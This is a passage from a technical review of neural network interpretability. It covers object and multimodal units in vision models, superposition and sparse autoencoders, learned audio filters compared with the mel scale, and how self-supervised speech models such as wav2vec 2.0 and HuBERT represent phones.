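In later layers, some units respond to whole objects. Around 2014 an MIT group that included Torralba trained a network of the 2012 design to recognize places, using more than two million pictures in 205 categories such as bedrooms and kitchens. The researchers then showed paid workers the image regions that activated each unit most strongly and asked them to name what the regions had in common. Many units in the last convolutional layer responded to objects such as lamps and pool tables, though the training labels were only for places.

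The lamp detectors were surprising because training had produced them without any lamp labels, whereas earlier systems usually needed labelled examples of each object they detected. Using lamps to recognize living rooms was less surprising, since a designer might well have thought of it.

InceptionV1 also combines object parts in ways that people can follow. Olah and colleagues describe separate sets of units for left-facing and right-facing dog heads. The two sets inhibit each other over several layers before a later unit combines them. In a related test, the researchers removed a unit that detected right-facing heads with necks, and the network then misclassified animals facing right. Yuille and Liu had hoped for models in which a person could trace an error to one part. In this test, the researchers could at least cause a predictable error by removing one part.

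CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, has units that respond to a much wider range of subjects. It was trained to match images with their captions, which covered far more subjects than the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. OpenAI researchers studied its image-processing half and found many multimodal units, which respond to the same subject in different forms. One responds to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man, the written word "spider", and other heroes and villains from the same stories. Another responds to "thank you" in English, French, German and Spanish. Some units reflect stereotypes, including one for terrorism that also responds to images of the Middle East.

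Single units in CLIP respond to both pictures and words, which suggests a way to make the model fail. When researchers attached a paper label reading "iPod" to an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod with near certainty. In another experiment, a researcher added the correct label in handwriting to pictures from CIFAR-10, and CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.4% to 100%. Critics pointed out that CLIP had to choose a single label for a scene that contained both an apple and the word "iPod", and that wording the possible captions more carefully greatly reduced such errors. The mistake is therefore more understandable than it first appears, but an engineer would still want to know about this kind of failure in advance.

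The inspection also left some of CLIP's abilities unexplained. CLIP could often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but the researchers found no unit for the city and no simple combination of units, such as "California" plus "city", that accounted for this.

### More features than units

Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualization revealed no subtle property that cats and cars share. Polysemantic units make weights hard to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the weight between them can represent 25 different relationships.

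They also found a case where the network mixed features that it had kept apart in an earlier layer. A unit in a middle layer detects cars by combining windows near the top with wheels near the bottom. In the next layer, the car feature is spread across several units that mainly detect dogs. They proposed that this is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by assigning each feature to a combination of units.

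In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah describes experiments on very small networks in which training can pack five features into two units when most features are absent from most inputs. If we plot the two units' outputs as a point on a sheet of paper, the five features are arrows of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart. To read off a feature, the network measures how far the point lies along that feature's arrow.

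If only feature 1 is present, its reading is 1. The features on either side read cos 72°, or about 0.31, and the other two read cos 144°, or about −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 and setting negative results to zero leaves feature 1 at 0.69 and the rest at zero. If features 1 and 3 are both present, each reads 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which also becomes zero. Feature 2, which lies between them, reads 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, so it is the only feature left in the output even though it was absent from the input.

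This overlap rarely causes errors if features 1 and 3 almost never occur together, as with cars and dogs in the same small part of a picture. But an unusual combination could produce an error that no one would predict from testing the features separately. Olah says that as long as researchers don't understand how features overlap, unknown behaviours could appear suddenly. The evidence for superposition is clear in very small networks, because the researchers chose the features themselves, but only suggestive in large ones.

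Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to separate the overlapping features. Researchers first record a layer's activity on a large number of images, which gives a list of numbers x for each image or position. A second network turns x into a longer list f, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds x from it:

f = max(0, Ax + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Here A and D are tables of weights, b and c are lists of constants, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts all of them to minimize

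‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fⱼ

This is nearly the same as the sparse coding LeCun described for image patches, but applied to a network's activity instead of pixels. Each column of D gives the combination of units that represents one feature. Researchers then examine each feature as they would a unit, using dataset examples and the other methods.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied an autoencoder to the early layers of InceptionV1. The ten known curve detectors left gaps in the range of orientations, and the autoencoder found additional curve features that filled some of them. It also split some polysemantic units into features with clearer meanings. Researchers who knew the curve family well had missed these additional curve features during months of studying individual units, because the features were spread across units that seemed to be doing other things.

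Newer vision models have far more features than anyone could study this closely. In 2025 Thomas Fel and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with a dictionary of 32,000 features on DINOv2. They found groups of features for object boundaries and for several depth cues, which a vision researcher of the 1990s would have recognized. But for classification, DINOv2 also relied on features that responded everywhere in a picture except on the object. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary before training, so 32,000 is not a count of what DINOv2 had learned, and the share of features that people can name depends on the dictionary as well as on the model.

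### Design ideas and unnamed features

High-low frequency detectors are a modest counterexample to the complaint that networks offered no design insight. Olah and colleagues call them perhaps "a small success" for the hope that people can learn useful ideas from trained models, and an engineer could add the same cue to a hand-built boundary detector. Ding and colleagues suggest that designers of vision systems could borrow the two-part structure they found in mice. Neither idea has yet been shown to produce a better recognizer. It also took people years of work to gain the insight from a network that had been classifying images successfully since 2014, before anyone understood these detectors.

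The demand for predictable failure is harder to satisfy. A designer who chose every feature could at least list them, but researchers studying a trained network have to discover its features. They can miss one because it isn't on their list of concepts, because no tuning curve varies the right property, or because it is spread over many units. In the fifth layer of InceptionV1 alone, researchers found many units that were too complicated to describe as simple shapes or textures but not specific enough to name as objects. Some appeared to be early stages of detectors for animal body parts, but they also responded to many other things.

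## Learned audio filters compared with the mel scale

The rediscovery of hand-designed features is easier to measure in audio than in vision. The mel formula gives a centre frequency for every band, so researchers can train audio filters and calculate how far their centre frequencies end up from the mel values. The published results seem to conflict, partly because the studies initialized their filters differently.

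### Making the front end trainable

A trainable front end replaces the fixed bands and logarithms of a mel front end with operations that backpropagation can adjust along with the rest of the recognizer. The version that Zeghidour, Teboul and colleagues (2021) describe in *LEAF* has three stages:

- **Filtering:** filters slide along the waveform as [-1, 0, 1] slid along a row of pixels. They come in pairs a quarter-cycle apart, and the front end squares both outputs and adds them. For a steady tone the two outputs are A cos θ and A sin θ, so the sum is always A², wherever the wave happens to be in its cycle.
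- **Pooling:** the front end smooths this energy over time with a bell curve and keeps one value every 10 milliseconds.
- **Compression:** in place of the logarithm, the front end computes (E/(ε + M)^α + δ)^r − δ^r for each band. E is the current energy, M is a running average of recent energy, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by M makes a steady hum fade and a sudden sound stand out. Training sets α, δ, r and the speed at which M forgets.

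The filters themselves can have more or less freedom. At 16,000 samples per second, a filter lasting 25 milliseconds has 401 weights, so 40 filters with free weights have 16,040. LEAF instead uses one-dimensional Gabor filters, each defined by a centre frequency and a width, which reduces the total to 80 numbers. Ravanelli and Bengio (2018) also use two numbers per filter in *Speaker Recognition from Raw Waveform with SincNet*, but theirs are the lowest and highest frequencies that the filter lets through, f₁ and f₂:

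g[n] = 2f₂ sinc(2πf₂n) − 2f₁ sinc(2πf₁n), where sinc(x) = sin(x)/x

The first term passes frequencies below f₂, and the second removes those below f₁. When Ravanelli and Bengio trained filters with free weights for comparison, some responded to several separate bands and others looked like noise.

### Learned scales that resemble mel

The best-known evidence against mel comes from *Fully Convolutional Speech Recognition*, in which Zeghidour, Xu and colleagues (2018) trained recognizers to predict letters from the waveform. The filters' weights were unconstrained and initialized at random. Sorting the trained filters by the frequency at which each responded most gave a scale with a logarithmic shape like mel's, but with more filters at low frequencies. The scale was similar whether the recognizers were trained on 80 hours of news read aloud or 1,000 hours of audiobooks, and whether they had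 40 filters or 80.

They concluded that the mel scale is suboptimal for speech recognition, and added that earlier studies had found similar scales. Those studies are weaker support than they seem, because they started from gammatone filters, which imitate the ear's filtering.

Coppieters de Gibson and Garner (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion about the mel scale in *Low-Level Physiological Implications of End-to-End Learning of Speech Recognition*. They trained SincNet on TIMIT, a small collection of read sentences labelled with speech sounds. In separate runs, they initialised 30 filters on the mel scale and on three other scales based on hearing. The Greenwood scale follows the positions of sensory cells along the inner ear, and the Bark and ERB scales come from measurements of how wide a band of frequencies the ear processes together.

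After training, the filters that started on the Bark scale were closer to mel (a distance of 0.0025) than to Bark (0.0037). Those that started on the Greenwood scale ended 0.0037 from mel and 0.0116 from Greenwood. Those that started on the ERB scale ended almost equally close to mel and Bark. Coppieters de Gibson and Garner concluded that the filters tend towards mel wherever they start.

This conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. All four starting scales concentrate filters at low frequencies, and no run started with evenly spaced or random filters. The distances also leave out filters that had grown wide, which made up about a fifth of the filters in the run that started with 30 filters on the mel scale. Filters that started on the Greenwood scale finished further from it than filters that started on mel did (0.0091), so they seem to have moved past mel instead of settling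 on it.

### Filters that stay near their start

Anderson, Kinnunen and Harte (2023) ran the missing control in *Learnable Frontends That Do Not Learn* by varying the initial frequencies of 40 LEAF filters. They placed the filters on the mel scale, on the Bark scale, evenly in hertz, or at random, then trained each version to detect speech in noisy recordings and, separately, to identify 397 bird species. Most of the energy in speech is between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, while birdsong extends from about 800 to 8,000 hertz, so filters that adapted well should have ended up at different frequencies for the two tasks.

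To measure movement, they treated each filter's response across frequencies as a probability distribution and computed the Jensen-Shannon distance between the response before training, P, and after, Q. With M as the average of the two, the distance is

D = √(½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M))

D is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the responses no longer overlap. For a bell-shaped filter that shifts slightly and keeps its width, D is approximately the shift divided by the filter's width at half its height. Neighbouring mel filters are about one such width apart, so a D of 0.13 means a filter has moved roughly 13% of the way to its neighbour.

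| Starting scale | Movement, speech | Movement, birds | Speech detection score (F1) | Bird accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spacing | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.862 | 73.4% |
| Bark | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.860 | 71.6% |
| Mel | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.858 | 71.8% |
| Random | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.807 | 71.5% |

In the bird task, the randomly initialized filters moved towards even spacing. Every other set roughly kept its initial arrangement. On speech, the randomly initialized filters scored well below the other three versions, though all four should have reached similar scores if training could reliably find the best filters. Mel spacing had no advantage over even spacing on either task, but the speech task only involved detecting speech, which is much easier than recognizing words.

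A filterbank that starts on the mel scale and ends near it is weak evidence that training rediscovered the scale. LEAF's filters, for example, started on the mel scale and stayed close to it after training on AudioSet, a large collection of everyday sounds. The lowest filter moved from about 100 hertz to 60, and the others changed little. The *LEAF* paper took this as a sign that mel is a strong starting point, but Anderson and colleagues show that filters initialized on other scales can also stay near where they started.

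The control has less bearing on the 2018 result, because those filters started at random and had free weights. A Gabor filter can only move by sliding along the frequency axis, and its output carries little information about frequencies outside its band, so training may have no signal pointing to a better position further away. A filter with free weights can develop a response at a distant frequency without passing through the ones between. The LEAF paper also tested filters with free weights that started on the mel scale, and those spread widely. The 2018 study therefore remains the best evidence from trained front ends that speech recognition favours a roughly logarithmic scale, although it covers only read English.

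The filters a network learns also depend on whether it is trained with labels. In *Learning neural audio features without supervision*, Yadav and Zeghidour (2022) trained LEAF and SincNet on AudioSet with and without labels. Training without labels required the network to match two segments of the same recording and reject segments from others. Under this training, randomly initialized LEAF filters spread over a broader range of frequencies and ended up almost evenly spaced, whereas with labels they stayed closer to their initialization.

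Yadav and Zeghidour tested the networks trained without labels by training a simple classifier on top to recognize spoken commands. LEAF's accuracy was 76.1% with randomly initialized filters and 75.0% with mel-initialized filters, a difference well within the variation between runs. SincNet's accuracy was 64.5% and 61.6%, respectively. AudioSet includes music, machines and animals, so training on it puts less pressure on filters to concentrate on the low frequencies that matter most in speech. Even so, the training did not move these filters towards the mel scale.

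### Deriving filters from the sounds themselves

Speech and hearing researchers had found ways to derive filters from data before any of these experiments. In the late 1990s, Hynek Hermansky and his colleagues applied linear discriminant analysis to the spectra of labelled speech. This method looks for a set of weights over the frequencies whose weighted sum differs as much as possible between speech sounds and as little as possible within each one. It maximizes the ratio

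variance between different speech sounds / variance within the same speech sound

A standard matrix calculation gives the best weights directly, so the result can't depend on a starting point, which was the problem that Anderson and colleagues found. Hermansky and his colleagues put no measurements of hearing into the calculation, but the weights still made finer distinctions at low frequencies than at high ones, as the ear does. This result supports the general shape of the mel scale, though not its exact formula.

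In 2002 Michael Lewicki looked for the filters that would represent natural sounds most efficiently, with outputs as independent of one another as possible. Animal calls gave long filters with similar bandwidths at all frequencies. Environmental sounds, such as snapping twigs, gave short filters whose bandwidth increased with frequency. Speech gave filters between these two types, and they resembled those that physiologists had measured in the auditory nerves of cats.

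These derivations explain more about perception than a trained recognizer usually does, because they offer a reason why an ear might divide up frequencies as it does. They also make a mel-like scale in a speech network less surprising. If finer resolution at low frequencies is useful for speech, an engineer copying the ear and a network trained on speech could arrive at similar filters independently.

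### Error rates with fixed and learned filters

With enough training data, learned filters usually perform about as well as mel filters or somewhat better. *Regularizing Learnable Feature Extraction for Automatic Speech Recognition*, by Vieting, Kannen and colleagues (2025), gives the closest recent comparison, on 311 hours of telephone conversations. The table shows it beside two earlier studies.

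| Task (error rate) | Mel filterbank | Learned filters | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| News read aloud, words | 4.1% | 3.7% | Zeghidour, Xu and colleagues |
| Audiobooks, harder recordings, words | 11.9% | 11.2% | Zeghidour, Xu and colleagues |
| Identifying speakers, TIMIT | 0.86% | 0.85% | Ravanelli and Bengio |
| Identifying speakers, audiobooks | 1.55% | 0.96% | Ravanelli and Bengio |
| Telephone conversations, words | 11.2% | 11.3% | Vieting and colleagues |

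Learned filters show the clearest gain in identifying speakers. Mel bands blur the fine pitch detail that distinguishes one voice from another, which does little harm when recognizing words. SincNet's filters concentrated around typical voice pitch and the main resonances of the vocal tract, so a person can see why they helped.

Learned filters did worse than mel on telephone speech at first. Vieting and colleagues measured an error of 11.5% with mel and 12.4% with learned filters, which fitted the training recordings too closely. They traced part of the problem to SpecAugment, a common training method that hides random blocks of neighbouring frequency bands so that a recognizer can't rely on any one of them. Mel bands are in order of frequency, but learned filters come in an arbitrary order, so a hidden block may contain unrelated frequencies. The researchers almost closed the gap by hiding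 frequencies in the sound itself, before the filters, and varying the tempo of the recordings.

*Phonetic Error Analysis of Raw Waveform Acoustic Models* (2026) reports the same dependence on data. When trained on TIMIT alone, networks using a mel filterbank made fewer errors on nearly every class of speech sound than those using learned filters. When the networks were first trained on a larger collection, those with learned filters did better on most classes.

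Some of the benefit credited to learned filters comes from other parts of the front end. Across eight audio tasks, LEAF raised average accuracy from 73.9% to 76.9%. Fixed mel filters with a trainable compression step reached 76.4%, so learning the compression accounted for most of the improvement. Similarly, Coppieters de Gibson and Garner reduced the error on speech sounds from 18.0% to 17.5% by training 30 SincNet filters instead of freezing them, and then to 16.8% by moving the first downsampling step from right after the filters to a later layer.

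### What current speech models use

Most of the open speech models of 2025 and 2026 whose designs are public still take log-mel input. OpenAI's widely reused recognizer Whisper takes 80 mel bands every 10 milliseconds, according to *Au-M-ol* (2026), which describes a medical system built on Whisper. *VISAI OpenSpeech* (2026) also uses 80 bands. Alibaba's recognizer Qwen3-ASR uses 128, according to *Pruned CTC for Memory-Efficient Large-Vocabulary ASR Training* (2026).

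A shortage of data can't explain all of these choices. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a related model whose audio encoder takes filterbank features as input, even though Alibaba trained the encoder from scratch on 20 million hours of recordings.

*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a public ranking that covered 86 systems in March 2026. Among the open ones, 28 used encoders based on the Conformer, a design that usually takes log-mel input, and 25 used Whisper's encoder. Another 15 used encoders that learn their filters from the waveform without labels, and the best of these ranked 53rd in English. However, that model covers more than 1,600 languages and beat Whisper's largest model on average across five other European languages, so its English rank is weak evidence about its front end. The makers of the closed systems mostly don't disclose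 what their systems use.

In Google's Gemma 4 family, the two smallest models use mel filterbanks, while the 12-billion-parameter model takes raw audio in chunks of 640 samples and has no separate audio encoder (*Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026). In *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) compared the activity of each layer in the larger model with log-mel energies, using a score that reaches 1 when weighted sums of one perfectly match weighted sums of the other. The score was very low at the input and rose to 0.95 by the third layer.

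The score shows that the third layer contains the information in the mel bands, even though the model did not start from the mel scale. This does not establish that the model rediscovered the scale, because the layer may divide up frequencies differently. Energies from evenly spaced bands overlap heavily with mel energies and might have scored nearly as high, but Harwath and colleagues do not report that comparison.

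Raw input has not made Gemma better at transcription. Harwath and colleagues cite a test on podcasts, audiobooks and online videos in which the 12-billion-parameter model got 23.9% of words wrong, compared with 11.8% and 11.1% for two smaller Gemma models. The larger model lacks the smaller models' audio encoder as well as their mel input, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the input. In *LLM can Read Spectrogram*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed most of the encoder from a Microsoft model but kept 80 mel bands. The average error was 7.12%, compared with 6.97% for a version with an encoder also trained from scratch. A large language model can evidently do much of an encoder's work when it still receives mel bands.

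### Why log-mel input survived

Leading vision systems stopped using hand-designed features within a few years of 2012, but audio systems had much less to gain from replacing the mel filterbank. SIFT and HOG produced most of an image's description and discarded much information that a network could have used. A mel filterbank is only a first step, comparable to the first layer of a vision network, and later layers can recombine its bands freely.

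Modern systems also use more bands, which makes the exact spacing less important. With 128 bands up to 8,000 hertz, the mel formula puts the lowest bands about 14 hertz apart, but a 25-millisecond frame can only separate frequencies that differ by about 40 hertz.

Mel input is also convenient. It reduces 16,000 samples per second to 100 frames, has no weights to train, and keeps its bands in frequency order, which methods such as SpecAugment rely on. The learned front end that Vieting and colleagues tested produced 750 numbers per frame instead of 80, which added about 11 million weights to the next layer. A developer who builds on Whisper's trained encoder has to use mel input because the encoder was trained on it.

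The original justification from human hearing has held up less well. The *LEAF* paper notes that researchers have revised the mel scale several times and could not replicate the listening experiments behind it. It also cites 2014 work in which Joakim Andén and Stéphane Mallat showed that small distortions of a sound change the output of mel filterbanks only slightly, a useful mathematical property that the filterbanks' designers had not aimed for.

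Wide bands at high frequencies help a recognizer cope with differences between voices, whether or not the mel scale describes human pitch perception accurately. For example, if a voice's frequencies all rise by 2%, a component at 5,000 hertz moves by 100 hertz. In a filterbank with 40 mel bands, the bands near 5,000 hertz are about 350 hertz apart, so a tone that started at the centre of one band loses about 29% of its energy to the next. With 40 evenly spaced bands, which are 195 hertz apart, it would lose about 51%.

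## Phonetic units inside speech networks

Mel filters belong to the first stage of a speech recognizer. Engineers who wrote recognition rules by hand put much of their knowledge into later stages, which they built on the units of phonetics, the study of speech sounds:

- A **phone** is a speech sound as someone actually produces it, written in square brackets, such as [b].
- A **phoneme** is a category of sound that can change the meaning of a word in a particular language. "Bad" and "dad" differ in one phoneme, /b/ or /d/. A phoneme can cover several phones, called its allophones. The p in "pin" comes with a puff of air and the p in "spin" does not, but English treats them as the same sound.
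- A **phonetic feature** is a property that many phones share. Voicing is vibration of the vocal folds. Place of articulation is where the mouth narrows or closes, and manner is how the air gets out: in a burst (plosives), as a hiss (fricatives) or through the nose (nasals). [b] and [p] are both plosives made with the lips and differ in voicing, as do [d] and [t], which are made with the tongue tip.

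*Computer Perception With Deep Learning*, LeCun's 2013 lecture slides, lists the stages of a learned hierarchy for speech: sample, spectral band, sound, phone, phoneme and word. LeCun put an ellipsis between "sound" and "phone", leaving any stages between them unspecified.

Later studies have made three claims about phones in networks: that a network's activity contains information about phones, that single units or codes correspond to phones, and that the recognizer's output depends on them. The evidence is strong for the first claim, mixed for the second and thin for the third.

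### Units that prefer certain sounds

*Exploring how deep neural networks form phonemic categories* (Nagamine, Seltzer and Mesgarani, 2015) examined single units in a network trained to recognize phonemes. From the first hidden layer onwards, some units responded most strongly to a particular manner or place of articulation, and this selectivity became clearer in deeper layers. Units selective for the same feature each responded to a different acoustic version of it. The pattern resembled recordings from the human auditory cortex, where Mesgarani had found sites that respond most strongly to plosives, fricatives or nasals.

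This network sorted sounds by phone, as expected of one trained on phone labels. Räsänen, Nagamine and Mesgarani (2016), in *Analyzing Distributional Learning of Phonemic Categories in Unsupervised Deep Neural Networks*, trained similar networks with and without labels. They then tried to identify the phone in each frame from the most similar patterns of activity in the same layer. In the networks trained with labels, accuracy rose by up to 11% compared with the mel input, and the speaker's gender became harder to detect. In those trained without labels, which learned to compress and rebuild the sound, accuracy rose by at most 2.7%.

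Räsänen and colleagues also found that the deeper layers of the labelled network had fewer single units that were highly informative about phones, although each deeper layer as a whole identified phones better. A unit that responds more strongly to some group of sounds is therefore not necessarily a phone detector.

### Learning from speech without labels

Larger networks have since learned phone-like categories without labels. They train on far more speech, and they learn to fill in missing sound instead of rebuilding their input. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou et al., 2020) introduced one of the most widely studied of these networks. Its convolutional layers turn the waveform into a list of numbers every 20 milliseconds. During training, the program hides about half of these lists, in stretches that average 0.3 seconds, and a transformer processes the rest.

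For each hidden moment, the network has to pick the right code out of 101 candidates. A code is a pair of entries, one from each of two learned lists of 320, so there are 102,400 possible codes. If s is the similarity between the transformer's output and a candidate, the training error is

−log( exp(s_true/κ) / Σ exp(s/κ) )

where the sum covers all 101 candidates and κ is a constant, 0.1. The error is small when the true code is much more similar than the others. The 100 wrong candidates come from other hidden moments in the same recording, so recognizing the speaker or the microphone gives little help. After training on 53,000 hours of audiobooks, the network needed only ten minutes of transcribed speech to reach a word error rate of 4.8% on clear recordings, with a separate language model helping to choose the words.

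*HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) also hides stretches of speech, but trains its network to predict which group each hidden frame belongs to. In the first round, a clustering program sorts frames into 100 groups by their MFCCs, the same kind of 39 measurements per frame that older recognizers gave to their Gaussian mixtures. In the second round, it sorts frames into 500 groups by the trained network's internal activity, and training starts again with those groups as targets. HuBERT's training uses no phonetic labels, but it begins with features that people designed to imitate hearing.

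Training the networks to predict hidden frames was essential. With 500 MFCC groups as targets, networks trained only on hidden frames had a word error rate of 18.4% after further training on transcripts. Networks trained only on visible frames had an error rate of 97.7%, because they could copy the clustering.

### How closely codes match phones

Researchers compare codes with phones by counting how often each pair occurs together. Take eight frames, four of [s] and four of [z]. Code A occurs on three frames of [s], code B on one of each, and code C on three frames of [z]. Hsu and colleagues use three scores:

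- **Phone purity** is the share of frames labelled correctly if each code stands for its most common phone. Here it is (3 + 1 + 3)/8, or 0.875.
- **Cluster purity** is the share of frames that have the most common code for their phone. Here it is (3 + 3)/8, or 0.75.
- **Phone-normalized mutual information** is the share of the uncertainty about the phone that the code removes, 1 − H(phone | code)/H(phone). H is uncertainty in bits. Without the code, it is 1 bit. With the code, uncertainty remains only for code B, which covers a quarter of the frames, so the score is 1 − 0.25/1 = 0.75.

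Phone purity alone can mislead, because it reaches 100% if every frame has its own code. Every set in the table therefore has 500 codes. For each set, a new network was trained to predict the codes and then trained further on transcripts. The last column gives that network's error on harder audiobook recordings.

| Source of the 500 codes | Mutual information score | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
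| MFCCs | 0.276 | 18.4% |
| Network from round one, layer 6 | 0.637 | 11.9% |
| Network from round two, layer 9 | 0.704 | 10.8% |

The codes moved much closer to phones without any phone labels, and recognition improved as they did. But Abdullah, Shaik and colleagues (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Self-supervised Discrete Representations of Speech*, found no one-to-one match between wav2vec 2.0's codes and phonetic categories. Each category was spread over many codes, more widely if its sound varied more, and similar sounds were spread over the codes in similar ways. With a larger set of codes, each phoneme gets a more specific group of them, according to *An Empirical Analysis of Discrete Unit Representations in Speech Language Modeling Pre-training* (2025).

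*Probing the phon\* representations of the Mimi codebooks* (2026) examines Mimi, which compresses speech into codes for language models. In two sentences read aloud by every speaker in the TIMIT collection, Mimi's main codes matched allophones better than phonemes. Each code covers 80 milliseconds, longer than a typical phone, so it may also carry details of the speaker's voice. *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds more information about accent in Mimi and another phonetically oriented system than in two systems designed mainly to reproduce sound. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) argues that networks also represent a phone's neighbours, using a separate set of directions for each position.

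### Phones and words, layer by layer

*Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model* (Pasad, Chou and Livescu, 2021) provides the most direct test of LeCun's hierarchy. In wav2vec 2.0, the last convolutional layers and first transformer layers closely tracked mel filterbank outputs. In the largest version, with 24 transformer layers, information about phones peaked at layer 11 and again at layers 18 and 19. It dipped between those peaks, where information about the identity and meaning of words was highest.

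This fits LeCun's order up to the middle of the network. The order then reverses, and the upper layers become more like the input again, probably because the network is trained to identify a hidden piece of sound. In the 12-layer version, information about phones and words peaked in about the same layers, so the two stages weren't clearly separate. In networks trained further to produce letters, the upper layers held more information about words, but not always about phones.

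The last layers changed most during training on transcripts, so Pasad and colleagues reset the top three layers to random weights before that training. With ten minutes of transcribed speech, the word error rate on clear recordings fell from 49.0% to 44.1%. With ten hours, resetting only the top layer lowered it from 11.3% to 10.9%.

Speech networks differ in which layers hold phone and word information. Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022), in *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models*, compared 11 networks and found that HuBERT and its relatives hold this information closer to the top. They linked this to the training task and suggested that the source of the training targets might matter more than the form of the task. *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0* (2025) attributes the difference to HuBERT's repeated rounds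 of clustering.

These networks may also represent words as more than strings of phones. *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could still identify many of the words after information about phonemes and short phoneme sequences was removed from the later layers of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. The networks may have derived the words from phones in earlier layers, but the word information in the later layers no longer depends on phones.

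### What a probe can and cannot show

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activity, without changing the network. In 2017, Belinkov and Glass used probes to compare how well phones could be identified from the different layers of a speech recognizer trained on transcripts (*Analyzing Hidden Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*).

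Suppose two units give the outputs (3, 1) and (4, 2) for two recordings of [b], and (1, 3) and (2, 4) for two recordings of [p]. A probe that subtracts the second output from the first gets 2, 2, −2 and −2. If it labels positive results [b] and negative results [p], it classifies all four recordings correctly, so the outputs contain information about voicing.

But suppose the next layer only adds the two outputs. It gets 4 and 6 for [b], and the same 4 and 6 for [p]. Nothing later in the network can then depend on the difference the probe found. The main objection to probes is that they can find information the model doesn't use.

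A powerful probe might also learn the categories itself rather than find them in the network. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to address this problem in work on language models. Researchers give each word an arbitrary label and train the same probe to predict it. If the probe does almost as well on these labels as on the real ones, its success on the real ones is weak evidence about the network. Another control is an untrained network. In the 2022 comparison, activity in networks with random weights changed little from layer to layer, so the trends in the trained networks came from training.

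These controls can show that training put the information there, but not that the recognizer uses it. In the 2022 comparison, two of the top layers of the large wav2vec 2.0 scored a respectable 0.6 for phone information, yet recognizers built on either layer failed to train.

Interventions directly test whether a network uses the information a probe detects, by changing the activity and observing the output. In the example, changing (3, 1) to (1, 3) switches the probe's prediction from [b] to [p], but the network's output stays the same because the next layer adds the two values and the sum is still 4. If the next layer subtracted them instead, the change could alter the transcript.

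### Adding and subtracting phonetic features

Some of the clearest evidence about how networks organize phones comes from Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d] - [t] + [p]*. They averaged a network's activity over the frames of each phone and tested whether voicing is a consistent direction:

activity for [b] ≈ activity for [p] + (activity for [d] − activity for [t])

To pass, the sum on the right had to be more similar to a real [b] than other phones were, but less similar than another [b]. The researchers applied the same test to many sets of four phones, covering 19 features. On English, HuBERT passed 94% of the tests, the related network WavLM 92% and wav2vec 2.0 61%. MFCCs passed 19% and log-mel spectrograms none. Many recognizers take only log-mel spectrograms as input, so a representation can evidently contain phonetic information without arranging it in a way that passes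 this test.

All three networks were trained only on English. WavLM still passed 93% of the tests on 95 other languages, but HuBERT fell to 45% and wav2vec 2.0 to 39%. About two thirds of these tests included a phone missing from the English set, so WavLM had learned something more general than a list of English sounds.

Choi and colleagues then trained a vocoder, a separate network that turns WavLM's activity back into sound. Adding the direction for lip rounding to the vowel in "see" lowered its resonances, as rounding the lips does, and produced a kind of vowel that English lacks. Adding more of a direction generally strengthened its effect, and all eight features they measured changed the sound in the expected way. Earlier probes they cite, by co-author Cheol Jun Cho and others, found that networks like WavLM carry information about vocal tract movements.

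These edits show what the directions contain, but not whether a recognizer relies on them, because the vocoder is not a recognizer. *Training-Free Cross-Lingual Dysarthria Severity Assessment via Phonological Subspace Analysis* (2026) uses such directions in HuBERT's activity to assess dysarthria, a disorder that makes speech hard to articulate. Nasal and oral consonants are well separated along one direction in healthy speech, but they overlap in dysarthric speech, and more so as the disorder becomes more severe.

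### Sparse features and changes to the output

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on HuBERT and on Whisper's encoder. Each autoencoder had 6,144 features, with about 50 active at a time. They labelled a feature with a phoneme if that phoneme accounted for more than half of the frames in which the feature was active. Using these labels, they identified the correct phoneme in 92% of frames for Whisper and 89% for HuBERT.

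Those figures come from a lenient test, which counted a frame as correct if any one of its active features had the right label. The features also didn't correspond one-to-one with sounds. To erase the spoken letter "A" from the activity, the researchers had to remove 1,152 features, about 19% of the dictionary. They could still recognize the other vowels until they had removed over 27%, so the features for different vowels were partly separate. The two networks also shared few features. In the last layer, only 180 of HuBERT's features had a close match in Whisper, though more than half reappeared when the researchers retrained the HuBERT autoencoder from a different random start.

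In one experiment, Aparin and colleagues changed the output of Whisper, a speech recognizer that sometimes detects speech in recordings of only noise or music. When they adjusted the 100 features most closely linked to this error, the rate of false detections fell from 37% to 11%. The word error rate on real speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%, but an adjustment three times as strong raised it to 98.4%. Whisper therefore depends on these features, or on something closely tied to them. However, the researchers chose the features because they separate speech from other sounds, a much coarser distinction than the one between [b] and [p].

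The matching experiment for phones would be to add the voicing direction to a speech recognizer's internal representation of the [p] in "pat" and check whether the recognizer outputs "bat". Neither Choi and colleagues nor Aparin and colleagues report such an experiment.

### Who supplied the phonetics

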